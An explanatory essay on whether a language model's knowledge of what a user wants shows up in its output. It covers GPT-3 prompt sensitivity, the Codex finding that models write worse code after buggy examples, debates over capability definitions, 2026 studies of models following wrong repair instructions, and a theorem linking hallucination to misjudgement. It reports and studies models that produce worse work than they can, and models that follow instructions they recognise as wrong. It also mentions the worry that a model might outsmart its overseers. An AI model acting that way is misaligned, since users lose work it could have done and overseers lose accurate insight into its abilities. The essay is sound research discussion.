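# Whether a language model that can represent what a user wants can also produce it

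## What is being inferred, and where did the idea come from?

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers make one by training a neural network on an enormous amount of human writing, repeatedly adjusting it to give a higher probability to the token that came next in the original. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The text a user supplies is called the prompt, and the model's output continues or answers it.

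A base model has been trained only on this kind of prediction. If the prompt is a question, the model may output an answer or more questions, since both occur in human writing. The *preface to simulacra and simulation selections from the work*, which introduces a collection built on the ideas of the pseudonymous researcher janus, describes base models as simulators of whatever process produced the document so far. The prompt usually contains too little information to determine which process that was. For example, a page of French with mistakes could be a pupil's homework or a textbook's list of common errors, and the likely continuations are different.

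Most models that the public uses have been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a smaller set of examples or rewards, often to make them follow instructions. Many now write out intermediate reasoning, called thinking, before the final answer. People also argue about whether a model has a world model, meaning internal structure that tracks how some domain works well enough to predict the effects of a change or action in it. A chess program has at least part of a world model of chess if it can work out where the pieces stand after a bizarre move, rather than only recite common openings.

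### The inference in three steps

Suppose a user wants a model to write an explanation of a letter from the tax office for an elderly parent. The user first asks what a good explanation would look like, and the model sensibly answers that it should be short and free of jargon, with the sum owed and the deadline at the top. The user may naturally conclude that the model will write a good explanation, and that it would do the same next week with another letter. That conclusion rests on three claims.

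1. **Representing what is wanted implies having the knowledge to produce it.** A model represents what is wanted if its answers or its internal activity carry information that separates outputs the user would accept from outputs the user would reject.
2. **Having the knowledge implies using it.** If the model has what it needs for a good output, that is what comes out.
3. **Success under the right prompt implies dependable success.** One good result, or a good rate of results with a well-chosen prompt, shows what to expect from repeated attempts and from the prompts that ordinary users write.

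Each claim can fail while the other two hold. A model could pick out the clearest of ten explanations and still get the tax rule wrong when writing its own. Another could get the rule right but write stiffly, like a government leaflet, because most text explaining tax letters is written that way. A third could write a good explanation when the user mentions the parent's age but a bad one when the user just pastes in the letter.

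### GPT-3 and the ability that was already there

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, gave a theoretical reason to expect a text predictor to contain a great deal of knowledge. A model learns to approximate the process that determined which token came next, and that process is human language as people have actually used it. Predicting a conversation between theoretical physicists requires some understanding of physics and of how physicists talk to one another. Reynolds and McDonell argued that a good enough predictor must therefore contain models of human behaviour and of the physical world. They did not think GPT-3 was a perfect predictor, but they thought it was close enough for this to matter.

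*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* introduced GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI, in 2020. A few-shot prompt contains several solved examples of a task followed by an unsolved one, while a zero-shot prompt contains no solved examples. GPT-3 did better with more examples, and its zero-shot score was often less than half its score with many. A common interpretation was that the model was learning the task as it read the examples.

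Reynolds and McDonell thought this was mostly wrong, and they used translation to test it. Ten pairs of sentences cannot teach anyone French, so if GPT-3 can translate French after reading them, the vocabulary and grammar must already have been in its weights. The examples presumably indicate which task the user has in mind, in which case a clear enough prompt should work without them. One prompt they tried was just the word "French", a colon and the sentence, then "English" and a colon. Another used a line of narration in which a masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase. The scores below, for two models that OpenAI offered at the time, are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

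| Prompt | Babbage (smaller) | Curie (larger) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format, ten examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Bare colon format, no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Bare colon format, one example | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Bare colon format, ten examples | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| "Masterful translator", no examples | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On the larger model, the bare format with no examples beat OpenAI's format with ten by more than five points. Adding a single example made the results worse. Reynolds and McDonell read the outputs and found that some treated the example sentence as an earlier part of the same story. On the smaller model, the bare format scored slightly below OpenAI's format with ten examples, but the masterful translator prompt did not.

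These results cover only one task and two models. An earlier OpenAI run with 64 examples scored 38.3 on a model of about Curie's size, higher than any score in the table, but Reynolds and McDonell could not repeat it because their access was limited. Examples may therefore do more than identify the task. The central argument still holds, because 64 pairs are too few to teach a model French.

Later the same year, the blogger nostalgebraist, signing as nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, argued that prompting is a bad way to find out what a model can do. In the comments, janus replied with a cleaner case, a small experiment in which GPT-3 sorted lists of five integers. GPT-3 sorted them correctly 28% of the time when janus described the task in plain English, 50% with ten solved examples, and 76% with no examples but with the request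 laid out in the style of Python code and documentation.

The Python version doesn't explain how to sort. The weights were the same in all three conditions, so whatever produced the 76% was already in the network when it scored 28%. Someone who tried only the plain description would have wrongly concluded that GPT-3 mostly could not sort five numbers. Getting a model to show an ability it already has, as opposed to teaching it a new one, is called elicitation. This result helps explain why people came to think that when a model fails, it may have the knowledge but not have been given the right prompt.

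That reading is fair but incomplete. The same three numbers also count against the idea that a model that succeeds under the right prompt will succeed dependably. A user who types a plain request gets a correct list only 28% of the time, and has no reason to suspect that pretending to write software documentation would help. Even a user who knows the trick gets a wrong list about one time in four, on a task that a child can do.

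The figures also don't establish what the ability was. janus did not know whether the plain description triggered a different, worse strategy or a corrupted version of the same one. nost doubted that GPT-3 had a sorting procedure at all, and suggested instead that it had compressed memories of many programming tutorials, including short lists shown before and after sorting. Some sort of average over those memories would usually put a short list of small numbers in order. A general procedure that some prompts fail to trigger should also work on longer lists, or on words, once the right prompt triggers it. An average over tutorials should fail as the lists become less like those in tutorials. In that case, a 76% score on five integers would be evidence only about lists of five integers, and "GPT-3 can sort" would be an overstatement.

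### What a score obtained by prompting measures

The essay janus was answering is a draft from July 2021. Its author gave up on finishing it and posted it that November, noting that they no longer fully endorsed some of its claims. But its argument about measurement is still the most useful early statement of what can go wrong with the inference.

The idea starts from a comparison with animal experiments. To find out whether a mouse can learn a maze, an experimenter puts food at the end. The mouse wants the food, so it will use the ability if it has it. nost called this kind of test "ecological". Prompting a base model is very different, because training rewarded the model for accurately predicting text by thousands of people, many of them ignorant or careless about the subject, rather than for correct answers as such. When the writer of a passage is about to make a mistake, the best prediction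 is the mistake. nost said, admitting some exaggeration, that a large part of the model's job is working out "which capabilities you're not supposed to reveal right now".

One consequence is that prompting tends to underestimate what a model has learned. This helps the case for hidden knowledge, and nost leaned on it hard. OpenAI's few-shot results put GPT-3 roughly level, on most tasks, with a fine-tuned version of BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller. Either GPT-3 could do far more than its prompted scores suggested, or the extra size had bought almost nothing, and no amount of prompting would show which. (nost later withdrew the claim that nobody knew how to find out, having read about a tuning method that made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size.)

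The other consequence is that a prompted score depends both on whether the model picks up what the user means and on whether it can do it. When a larger model scores higher than a smaller one, part of the gain may come from being better at guessing what the person who wrote the prompt was trying to test, though people generally say that the model got better at the task. janus's follow-up work on translation, which nost quotes, illustrates this. When GPT-3 failed on a zero-shot translation prompt, it often failed completely, producing a blank line or repeating the French phrase. BLEU averages over a whole dataset, so uniformly clumsy translations can score the same as a mixture of excellent translations and blanks. janus checked which it was, and the results favoured the mixture, meaning that adding examples mostly raised the share of sentences that GPT-3 attempted.

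nost did a smaller check of the same sort on American presidents. OpenAI had published a chart on which small models appeared to believe that every president was George Washington, with the correct order emerging only at around three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). nost replaced the question-and-answer format with a plain list of presidents and their terms, and looked at how the models ranked each possible next name. Small models often had the right name somewhere in their top ten even when it was not their first choice. So some information about the order was there, too weak to decide the output. Whether that counts as knowing the order of the presidents depends on what a user needs from it. Someone who wants the name of the eleventh president gets the wrong name.

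The person searching for a prompt that works also brings their own knowledge of language and of the task, so the test measures the human and the model together. nost limited this objection, conceding that if someone found "some prompt that always works across every variation of the task", the model must really know how to do it. That standard is demanding but good, and the 76% prompt does not meet it, because it failed on about a quarter of lists even though nobody varied the task.

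What does a middling score mean, then? nost imagined a student who gets half the marks on a mathematics test, and listed five ways that could happen:

1. The student knows the techniques for half the questions and is stumped by the rest.
2. The student could do every question but gets tired or distracted.
3. The student could do every question but fails on half of them at random, in a way nobody can predict or explain.
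4. The student could do every question but trips over wording, missing "solve for X" where "find X" would have been fine.
5. The student is playing the part of a student of some unspecified skill, and after one stray slip keeps making the same slip because the character would.

When people make mistakes, we assume they didn't know something or weren't paying attention, so an exam mark lets us guess how they will do later. nost thought that language models constantly fail in other ways: at random, because of how a prompt is phrased, and because they are playing a role.

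The list matters to the inference because a model that scores 50% may have all the knowledge or only half of it. The remedy also depends on the cause. A model that lacks the knowledge needs more training. One that has trouble with the wording needs a better prompt, and one that is playing a mediocre student may need only a prompt that suggests a good one. If the model fails at random, the user can make several attempts but needs some way to tell which is right. In every case except the gap in knowledge, the model has the knowledge and does not use it. If a better prompt raises the score, that is therefore evidence that the model had the knowledge, and evidence against the claim that having it means using it.

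nost went further than this, on the strength of having read tens of thousands of samples, and found it hard to credit a language model with any definite capability at all. The samples showed a model getting a fact right, then wrong, then right again. This part is an impression, and nost presented it as one. It was an impression of 2021 models.

### janus's reply, and how the forecast turned out

janus agreed with more of this than one might expect. The sorting figures were in fact offered in support of nost's picture of disconnected successes, and janus too saw no central store of skills that the model drew on whatever the prompt. The disagreement was over whether it would last.

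In janus's view, ambiguous prompts and half-hearted role-play were difficult but tractable problems that would get easier as models grew. Larger models respond more precisely to prompts and to fine-tuning. OpenAI's instruction-tuned models were already fairly reliable at attempting a one-line command that a base model might continue in any number of ways. Janus also expected people to automate the work of finding the right wording, through prompt search, filtering of outputs, and larger systems built around the model.

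janus also had an argument for why modest improvements might have large effects. Take a task that needs 100 tokens in a row without a fatal error. If each token is acceptable 90% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 0.9¹⁰⁰ of the time, which is roughly 1 in 38,000. At 99% per token it succeeds about 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. A gradual gain per step turns into a sudden gain on the task. The sum assumes that errors are independent and that nothing can repair them, and janus called it a simplification. nost thought the argument was new and good, but pointed out that ordinary prose is also a long chain of tokens and improves smoothly with scale, so the sudden jump should appear only on tasks whose per-step success rate happens to be passing through the critical range.

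Sorting results from later models supported janus's view. In a rerun, davinci-002, a later OpenAI base model, sorted five-number lists easily under any prompt. It sorted ten-number lists correctly about 60% of the time with or without the Python framing, but adding 32 solved examples unexpectedly lowered that to about 25%. In the same rerun, Mixtral 8x7B, an openly available base model, showed no meaningful difference between prompts. So the prompt sensitivity that janus measured was partly specific to GPT-3, and it faded on sorting as models improved. The davinci-002 result suggests that it can return with longer lists.

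nost had also made a forecast. The essay granted that a perfect predictor of text would have most human abilities, and doubted that any feasible increase in size would get models noticeably closer. Larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not, and little would come of their abstract reasoning.

That forecast has failed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In one of the independent checks, described by Rubinstein (2026) in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, all 175,187 files compiled, the theorems depended only on Lean's three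 standard axioms, and a separately written second checker found no errors. Little of the description "banal" still holds, although we can't tell from the proof how much of the gain came from scale alone, because Claude differs from GPT-3 in its training as well as its size.

The argument about measurement does not depend on the forecast, and the proof does not change it. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the result came from months of repeated work with Claude under an expert's guidance. It shows what a human and a model can achieve together, the combination nost complained about, with a proof checker added to catch errors. Torres contrasts this with OpenAI's release, the month before, of 377 mathematical results, most of them from a single prompt. The human contribution there looks much smaller, but a list of successes does not show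 how often the model fails. Someone would have to vary the wording and count the successes to learn how often the same model would solve a comparable problem when another person worded it.

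## When does a model count as able to do something?

GPT-3 sorted lists correctly 28% of the time under one prompt and 76% under another. Whether it could sort depends on what "could" means, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) proposed a definition precise enough to test.

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" (Chen et al., 2021) introduced Codex, a family of GPT models that OpenAI had fine-tuned on public Python code. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues looked for problems that would persist or get worse as models became more capable. One candidate was a model that can help the user but doesn't. Researchers often call a model aligned with a user if it intends to do what the user wants, but it is unclear what a text predictor intends, or whether it intends anything. Chen and colleagues thought that if Codex was "trying" to do anything,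 it was trying to continue the prompt in the manner of its training data. It should then follow confused code with more confused code, however good it is at writing clean code.

They replaced the talk of intentions with two definitions. A model is *capable* of a task X if it has the capacity to perform X, even if that capacity is latent. Either of the following is enough to show this:

- Someone can make the model perform X by prompting it, by fine-tuning it on far less data than its original training used, by altering the network directly, or by some other technique that draws on abilities already in the model.
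- Some other task Y requires doing X, and the model is capable of Y.

A model is *intent misaligned* if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, even though it can output A and can tell whether the user wants A or B. If it can't produce A, it is merely incompetent.

This standard is generous because one working prompt establishes an ability, while no number of failed prompts can rule one out. A model can also have an ability it never uses. Whether a model always uses the knowledge it has is therefore an empirical question, and the Codex experiment was an attempt to show that it does not.

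### Three worked examples, with and without bugs

The experiment used 158 short programming problems, each with a description of what a Python function should do and tests to check the result. For 30 of the problems, Chen and colleagues also wrote a solution containing a subtle bug of a kind common in real code. For example, one function has to sort the letters within each word of a sentence. The buggy version uses the variable for the whole sentence instead of the one for the current word. It runs without errors and gets single words right, but given two words it sorts the letters of the entire sentence twice.

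Codex then attempted all 158 problems. Some prompts began with three other problems and their correct solutions, some began with three other problems and buggy solutions, and some had no examples. Some also had a comment just before the task with an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs.

Chen and colleagues' plot shows that Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and that the gap was larger in larger models. They wrote that the comment asking for correct code "helps a little but does not fix the problem". Codex also did significantly worse with no examples than with correct ones. The largest Codex model, with 12 billion parameters, solved 28.8% of the full set of 164 problems when it had one attempt at each and no examples.

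"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" argues that Codex was misaligned. Codex writes fewer bugs after good examples, so it is capable of writing fewer bugs. But it writes more bugs after buggy examples, even when the prompt includes a comment asking for correct code.

The argument also requires Codex to be able to tell what the user wants, but Chen and colleagues did not test this. They assumed that someone could easily fine-tune the model to detect the instruction. That is very probably true, but only because the definition is so lenient, since fine-tuning could teach almost any network to recognise a fixed sentence. The user wants a function that passes its tests, and representing that takes much more than recognising a sentence. Prompts without a comment also contained no instruction to detect.

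The evidence that Codex could have done better is stronger, though it only concerns the share of problems solved. Codex solved a larger share after good examples than after bad ones, so it must have had some ability that it wasn't using after the bad ones. But a user can't tell from this which of the failed problems it could have solved.

Chen and colleagues took the growing gap as a sign that the problem would get worse with scale. Some of the growth may be simple arithmetic, because a small model that solves almost nothing can't score much lower. Still, nothing in the trend suggests that size alone was fixing the problem.

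### Objections, and Barnes's replies

Three subtly wrong functions in a row may be so unusual that Codex can no longer write good code after reading them, in which case the failure is one of ability. Chen and colleagues raised this possibility and thought it unlikely to be a large factor, since GitHub is full of poor code and they had chosen common kinds of bug. Their reasoning seems right about the individual bugs but less obviously right about the whole prompt, because few real files contain a comment warning that the code above may be wrong and asking for correct code below. A useful control would be to show Codex three correct solutions in an equally unusual style. If those hurt its performance as much as the bugs did, unfamiliarity would be the more likely cause.

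In an online discussion of the definition, a critic asked what kind of thing A and B are. If they are two particular programs, the model must be able to write exactly program A and to tell whether the user wants exactly A or exactly B, which isn't very useful to know. If they are properties, such as "working code" and "buggy code", users prefer working code when everything else is equal, but they also want code that is short, clear and free of profanity. To call a model misaligned, one would then have to show that it could have done better on all these properties taken together, and that it understands well enough how the user would trade one against another. The critic thought the Codex example would probably meet even this higher standard.

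Beth Barnes, who co-wrote the Codex paper, replied that the definition was meant to apply to properties. Barnes accepted that it contains an unstated "all else being equal" but didn't expect this to change many conclusions about the models of the time. Ideally, A would be the answer the user considers best and B would be every worse answer, but narrower categories are easier to study. Barnes also argued against judging single cases, because even a classifier that guesses at random is sometimes right, so anyone could pick out a few cases in which a model seemed to know what the user wanted.

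The critic also argued that success at task Y can't establish that a model can do task X, because nobody can know from the outside that Y requires X. Long multiplication as taught in schools involves adding partial products, but a model that multiplies correctly may use another method. Even if the model does add internally, doing addition is different from outputting a sum. Without an examination of the model's internals, success at Y shows at most that the model contains enough information for X.

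Barnes agreed that the definition needs assumptions about what happens inside the model, and described a case that makes the difficulty worse. The part of a network that works out X might feed into the part that makes plans, but have no connection to the part that produces text. People also have knowledge that they use but can't put into words. No prompt or fine-tuning would get X out of such a model, but the model could still act on it. This mattered to Barnes because the underlying worry was that a model could outsmart its overseers by using knowledge they don't have.

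*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes two senses of capability. In the first, a model reliably behaves in a certain way over a stated set of inputs. In the second, some circuit inside the model can perform the computation, whether or not the circuit is ever active. Barnes's imagined planner has the capability only in the second sense. That is reason for concern if the plans are dangerous, but someone who wants a good explanation of a tax letter needs a model that reliably produces one.

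Barnes also drafted a practical measure of how often a model does obviously worse than it can. Human labellers would look for signs such as a wrong answer to something the model gets right in another context, or a large improvement from a prompt that adds no information about the task. To check whether a prompt adds information, Barnes asked whether it would help a human do better. A prompt that explains how to solve the problem would help a human too, so a better score under it is weak evidence that the model already had the ability. Another suggestion, which would directly test what the Codex appendix assumed, was to fine-tune a model on a small set of human judgements about which outputs met the user's intent, then count how often the model produces outputs that it classifies as failures.

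### Could do, and does as well as it could

In *What is the alignment problem?*, Jan Leike, also a Codex author, distinguishes capability from alignment more simply. A system is capable if it could do the intended task, and aligned if it does the task as well as it could. Any failure is then a capability problem, an alignment problem or both.

Leike acknowledged that it is hard to tell whether a model is unable to do something or is able but doesn't do it. A customer service representative who doesn't answer a question may not know the answer, or the employer may have forbidden giving it, and the caller can't easily find out which. Experimenters can investigate a language model more easily because they can run the same network again with a different prompt, as they did in the Codex experiment that Leike cites.

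Leike's version is also stricter. Under the Codex definition, a model doesn't count as misaligned if it can't tell what the user wants. Under Leike's, it seems to be enough that the model could have done the task better, so a Codex model that couldn't tell that the user wanted working code would still have an alignment problem. One could reply that a model that can't tell what the user wants couldn't have done the task in that situation, but whether that is right again depends on what "could" means.

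### Competence and know-how

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker actually says when tired, distracted or short of memory. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) restates the distinction without assuming that models know things the way people do. It defines performance as how closely behaviour meets some standard of success, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can therefore perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite having it because of panic.

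The distinction between competence and performance supports OpenAI's reading of the Codex results. Codex's score after correct examples is the better measure of its competence, because those examples bring conditions closer to ideal, and the buggy examples lower only its performance. But someone still has to specify which conditions are ideal, and GPT-3's sorting results show that these can be hard to guess from the task.

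Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing *that* something is so from knowing *how* to do something in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Someone can recite the rules of chess and the standard advice and still play badly, while a good player may be unable to state the advice. Ryle argued that skill can't consist in consulting facts before acting. Consulting facts is itself something people do well or badly, so doing it skillfully would require consulting other facts first, and so on without end. Philosophers still dispute this. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing *that*, namely knowing that a certain way is a way to do it.

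On Ryle's view, a model that correctly lists what a good explanation of a tax letter needs shows that it knows some facts about explanations. To show know-how, it would have to write good explanations of many letters. Ryle said we can tell a marksman's skill from a lucky bull's-eye by watching more shots, after the wind has picked up or the target has moved. Putting three buggy functions at the top of a file is a similar change in conditions, and Codex performed worse under it. Codex therefore counts as less capable by Ryle's test than by OpenAI's definition, under which one favourable set of conditions is enough.

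Ryle also gives the example of a clown who trips and tumbles much as a clumsy person does, but whose falls display skill. Codex's extra bugs could likewise be a competent imitation of careless code. One way to test this is to give Codex a good reason to write correct code and see whether the extra bugs disappear. The comment asking for correct code gave it such a reason and helped only a little.

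### Failing at a task and not attempting it

The clown example suggests that whether a model counts as able to do something should depend partly on what its output was aimed at. Harding and Sharadin (2024) build a definition on this idea in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They think that most people in machine learning implicitly hold a simpler view, on which a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under at least some conditions. The conditions include the prompt and the method of choosing each token. This view resembles the prompting part of the Codex definition, but it also requires reliability.

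Harding and Sharadin object that a model can succeed reliably by coincidence. Suppose Kevin separates genuine Ming vases from forgeries with great accuracy, but only because he sorts vases by condition and the forgeries happen to be battered. He can't detect forgeries. Likewise, if a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34, the model's correct answer is no evidence that it can add.

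On their definition, a model is able to do a task if, under some conditions, its outputs reliably succeed across many instances of the task when the best explanation of those outputs is that they were directed at the task. They call such an output a case of "trying", without claiming that the model has a will. Their behavioural test for trying is that the output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, such as replacing 23 with 24, and stay the same when the change doesn't matter, such as writing "plus" for the plus sign. The evaluator discards every output that fails the test and counts successes among the rest.

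In the Codex experiment, a bug in an earlier, unrelated function doesn't change what the current function should do. If Codex's outputs were directed only at solving the problem, they should have been equally good after buggy and correct examples, but they were worse after buggy ones. A better explanation is that Codex was matching the quality of the code around it. Harding and Sharadin would then have reason to discard the outputs written after buggy examples and judge Codex on those written after correct ones. Codex might still not do very well. With no examples it solved 28.8% of the problems, which is far from reliable on the whole set, so it would be safer to credit it with an ability to solve certain kinds of problem.

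An evaluator can explain away any failure by saying the model wasn't trying. To prevent this, Harding and Sharadin require the evaluator to choose the test for trying in advance, and they warn against claims about ability when few outputs pass it. They also concede that behaviour alone may not show what the model was trying to do. In translation, for example, almost any change to the input matters, so there is little to hold constant.

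Their definition also allows narrower claims about what a model can do in the setting where people will use it, under only the conditions those people can vary. This narrower ability matters more to a programmer whose own files contain subtle bugs. A test of it should include the buggy prompts, which makes Codex look less capable.

### Unfair tests

Millière and Rathkopf worry about the opposite mistake, which is to conclude from a failure that the ability is missing. They describe three sorts of interference that can hide a competence:

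1. **The test demands something extra.** If researchers ask a model which of two sentences is more grammatical, it may choose wrongly even though it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one. The question tests whether the model can make explicit judgements about grammar, as well as whether it tracks grammar.
2. **The model has too little room to compute.** A model that fails when it must answer at once may succeed when it can write out intermediate steps. One experimental model filled a blank in a sentence wrongly after a few rounds of internal processing and correctly after more.
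3. **Another mechanism gets in the way.** Small networks that learn modular addition (the kind used on clock faces) can form a general method for it while memorised answers still spoil their results. The scores on new sums improve later, when training clears the memorised answers out.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a base model can't answer a psychological test in the required format but shows the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to possible completions. This resembles the case of the small models that often ranked the right president in their top ten.

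The Codex result doesn't clearly fit under the third heading, because imitating the surrounding code may have been part of how Codex wrote correct code, rather than something that got in the way. By Millière and Rathkopf's criterion, a cause of failure is separate from the competence if it lies in parts of the system that don't contribute to success when things go well. Codex did better after good examples than after none, so imitation may well have contributed to its successes. If it did, one can't find Codex's true ability by discounting the imitation that produced the extra bugs. Millière and Rathkopf say the most direct way to settle such questions is to look inside the model, and the Codex experiment measured only outputs.

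They also warn against dismissing an ability because the model's method differs from a human's, but they require the method to be general. By this standard, a network that has learned an unusual algorithm for addition is competent at it, unlike one that relies on a giant table of memorised sums.

A fair test must also hold people to the same standard. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that researchers often discount human mistakes as performance errors but expect near-perfect scores from a model before calling it competent. A programmer adding to a carelessly written file may well write careless code too. The Codex experiment didn't compare the model with people, so we can't tell from it how unusual the model's behaviour was.

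### Newer models and wrong instructions

Codex was a text predictor with no training to follow instructions, so its weak response to a comment may be poor evidence about later models. Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026), in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, tested five models that were current in early 2026. Each had to repair 538 faulty Python programs under three conditions: with an instruction that correctly identified the bug, with a confidently worded instruction that placed the bug in the wrong part of the code, and with no instruction about the cause.

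The design fits a set of measurements in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text. It defines capability at a task as the probability of success when an experimenter fixes the state of the information that the task depends on. If the experimenter adds nothing, the result is natural capability. Correct information gives intrinsic capability, and corrupted information gives resilience. A single score can't stand in for all three, as the repairs show:

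| Model | Solved with correct instruction | Solved with wrong instruction | Solved only with correct instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 518 | 459 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 485 | 323 | 175 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 484 | 353 | 147 |
| GLM-5 | 466 | 302 | 187 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 397 | 313 | 118 |

In one case the program had to recognise which of seven shapes appeared on a grid. The function that checked for one shape lacked a line returning "true", so the program never went on to check for the next. Given the correct instruction, Qwen3-Coder produced a repair that passed all 24 tests. The wrong instruction placed the bug in the function that checked for a different shape. Given that instruction, Qwen3-Coder changed the shape definitions, did not add the missing line, and produced a program that crashed on every test.

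The table exaggerates the harm done by bad advice. The correct instructions tell the model what to fix, so the drop from the first column to the second includes the loss of a very good hint. By Barnes's standard, the drop isn't clean evidence of unused ability either, because the hint would help a human programmer too. The runs with no instruction are a fairer baseline. The three openly available models (Kimi, GLM and Qwen) did better on those runs than with the wrong instruction, so the bad advice did keep them from making repairs they could have made. Jaiswal and colleagues say the same of all five models in their text, but only of those three in the caption to their graph.

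Jaiswal and colleagues also tested an assumption made in the Codex appendix. In a separate test, they showed each model the faulty program and the wrong instruction, and asked whether the instruction identified the real cause. The models overwhelmingly answered that it did not. The researchers conclude that models recognise bad instructions and follow them anyway.

That is probably right in many cases, but the models judged only wrong instructions, so a model that called every instruction wrong would have scored perfectly. The test would also need to include correct instructions to show that a model can tell good advice from bad, which is close to Barnes's point about random guessing. Asking about a mistake also draws attention to it, so a model that spots the mistake when asked may never have checked for it while repairing the code. The user's wishes are also less clear than they look, since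 a person who gives an instruction presumably wants both working code and a model that follows the instruction.

Jaiswal and colleagues then took the programs that a wrong instruction had made worse and had another model write up to five more wrong instructions, each based on the latest version of the code. The model doing the repairs also saw a failing test each time. Its chance of escaping the bad advice did not rise from one round to the next. When the advice stopped and the models had five attempts to repair the damage, most of the programs still failed. These programs had already gone wrong under bad advice, so the result doesn't show how often an ordinary user would end up with a program in that state.

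They also report that more thinking did not improve repairs on a sample of 100 problems, and often made them worse. But each call was limited to 5,000 tokens, and most of the models used them all on thinking before writing any code. Runs that ended this way counted as failing every test. Millière and Rathkopf describe this lack of room to compute, and it leaves open how the same models would have done with enough tokens to finish.

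## Does knowing what a good answer looks like mean being able to produce one?

A model that knows what a good answer looks like may be able to state the rule such an answer must meet, recognise answers that meet it, or both. Producing a good answer is a separate ability, but the first step of the inference assumes that it comes with the other two.

It can be easy to recognize a correct answer and very hard to produce one, as when factoring a large number. Suppose a user asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. Anyone who can multiply can use the request to confirm that 83 and 97 are correct. But the request gives no method for finding them except trying candidates until one works. That takes at most 88 divisions for 8,051. For a 600-digit number with two large factors, it would take far longer than the age of the universe, though a computer could still check a proposed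 answer in a fraction of a second.

Better methods of factoring need knowledge that isn't in the test for a correct answer. Someone who notices that 8,051 is 90² − 7² can immediately write it as (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). A program could therefore perfectly represent what counts as a correct factorization and still be unable to find one.

So the first claim is false as a general rule. It could still be mostly true of language models, because a model learns to recognise good answers from the same text it learns to write from, and it uses the same network for both.

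### Good production implies good recognition, but not the reverse

A base model's probabilities for possible answers determine what it outputs. One can also use them to judge answers, by accepting those with a high enough probability. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model whose probabilities are a poor way to judge answers must also output many errors.

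"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses birthdays as an example. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. For any person there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know".

To measure how well a model judges, Kalai and colleagues imagine a test made of questions with proposed answers. Half the pairs come from the training distribution, which they assume contains only valid answers. The other half combine a question with a wrong answer picked uniformly at random. The judge accepts an answer if the model gives it a probability above 1/364 or, in general, above one divided by the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For any error-free training distribution and any base model:

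**err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − max|V_c| / min|E_c| − δ**

- **err** is the probability that the model outputs an invalid answer.
- **err_iiv** is the share of the test that the judge gets wrong ("iiv" is short for "is it valid").
- **max|V_c| / min|E_c|** is the largest number of valid answers to any question, divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. For birthdays it is 2/364, or about 0.0055.
- **δ** is the difference between the total probability that the model puts on accepted answers and the probability that the training distribution puts on them. Ordinary training tends to make δ small, because otherwise the model could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

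Suppose users ask about 100 people equally often, and the training text always gives a date. The model has memorised 60 of the birthdays. For the other 40, it spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates, so each gets 1/365, just below the threshold. The judge therefore rejects every date for those people, including the right one. This means it misclassifies 40% of the valid half of the test, or 20% of the whole test. δ is zero because the model and the training text both put 60% of their probability on accepted answers. The bound is 2 × 0.20 − 0.0055, so the model must give a wrong date at least 39.4% of the time. Its actual error rate is 39.9%.

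The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. If the judge accepts a wrong answer, the model outputs that answer with probability at least twice its share of the test. If the judge rejects right answers and δ is small, the model must put about as much probability on rejected answers as the training text does. Each rejected answer gets at most 1/364, so the right ones can receive very little of that probability, and nearly all of it goes to wrong answers.

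Rearranging the inequality shows that a model that rarely produces errors also rarely misjudges answers on this test. If a model outputs errors 2% of the time and δ is 0.01, its judge gets at most about 1.8% of the test wrong.

The converse of the theorem is false, as a simple case shows. Suppose that for each person a model puts half its probability on the right birthday and half on one particular wrong date, say the birthday of the person's spouse. The judge accepts both dates. But a wrong date picked at random is the spouse's birthday only one time in 364, so the judge gets only 0.14% of the test wrong and δ is again zero, even though the model outputs the wrong date half the time.

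Under the theorem, good production implies good recognition only when δ is small. Suppose the model that memorised 60 birthdays said "I don't know" about the other 40 people. It would make no errors, but its judge would be as bad as before. The inequality would still hold because δ would rise to 0.4. δ is usually small for base models, but less often after developers train a model on rewards.

The theorem's judge also only reads off the model's probabilities, which is different from what a user would normally mean by recognition. A model asked whether 83 × 97 = 8,051 can multiply and correctly answer yes, yet when asked for the factors of 8,051 it may give 83 and 97 no higher a probability than other numbers. The user would call the correct check good recognition, but the theorem's judge would reject the right factors because their probability is no higher.

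### Correct definitions, wrong examples

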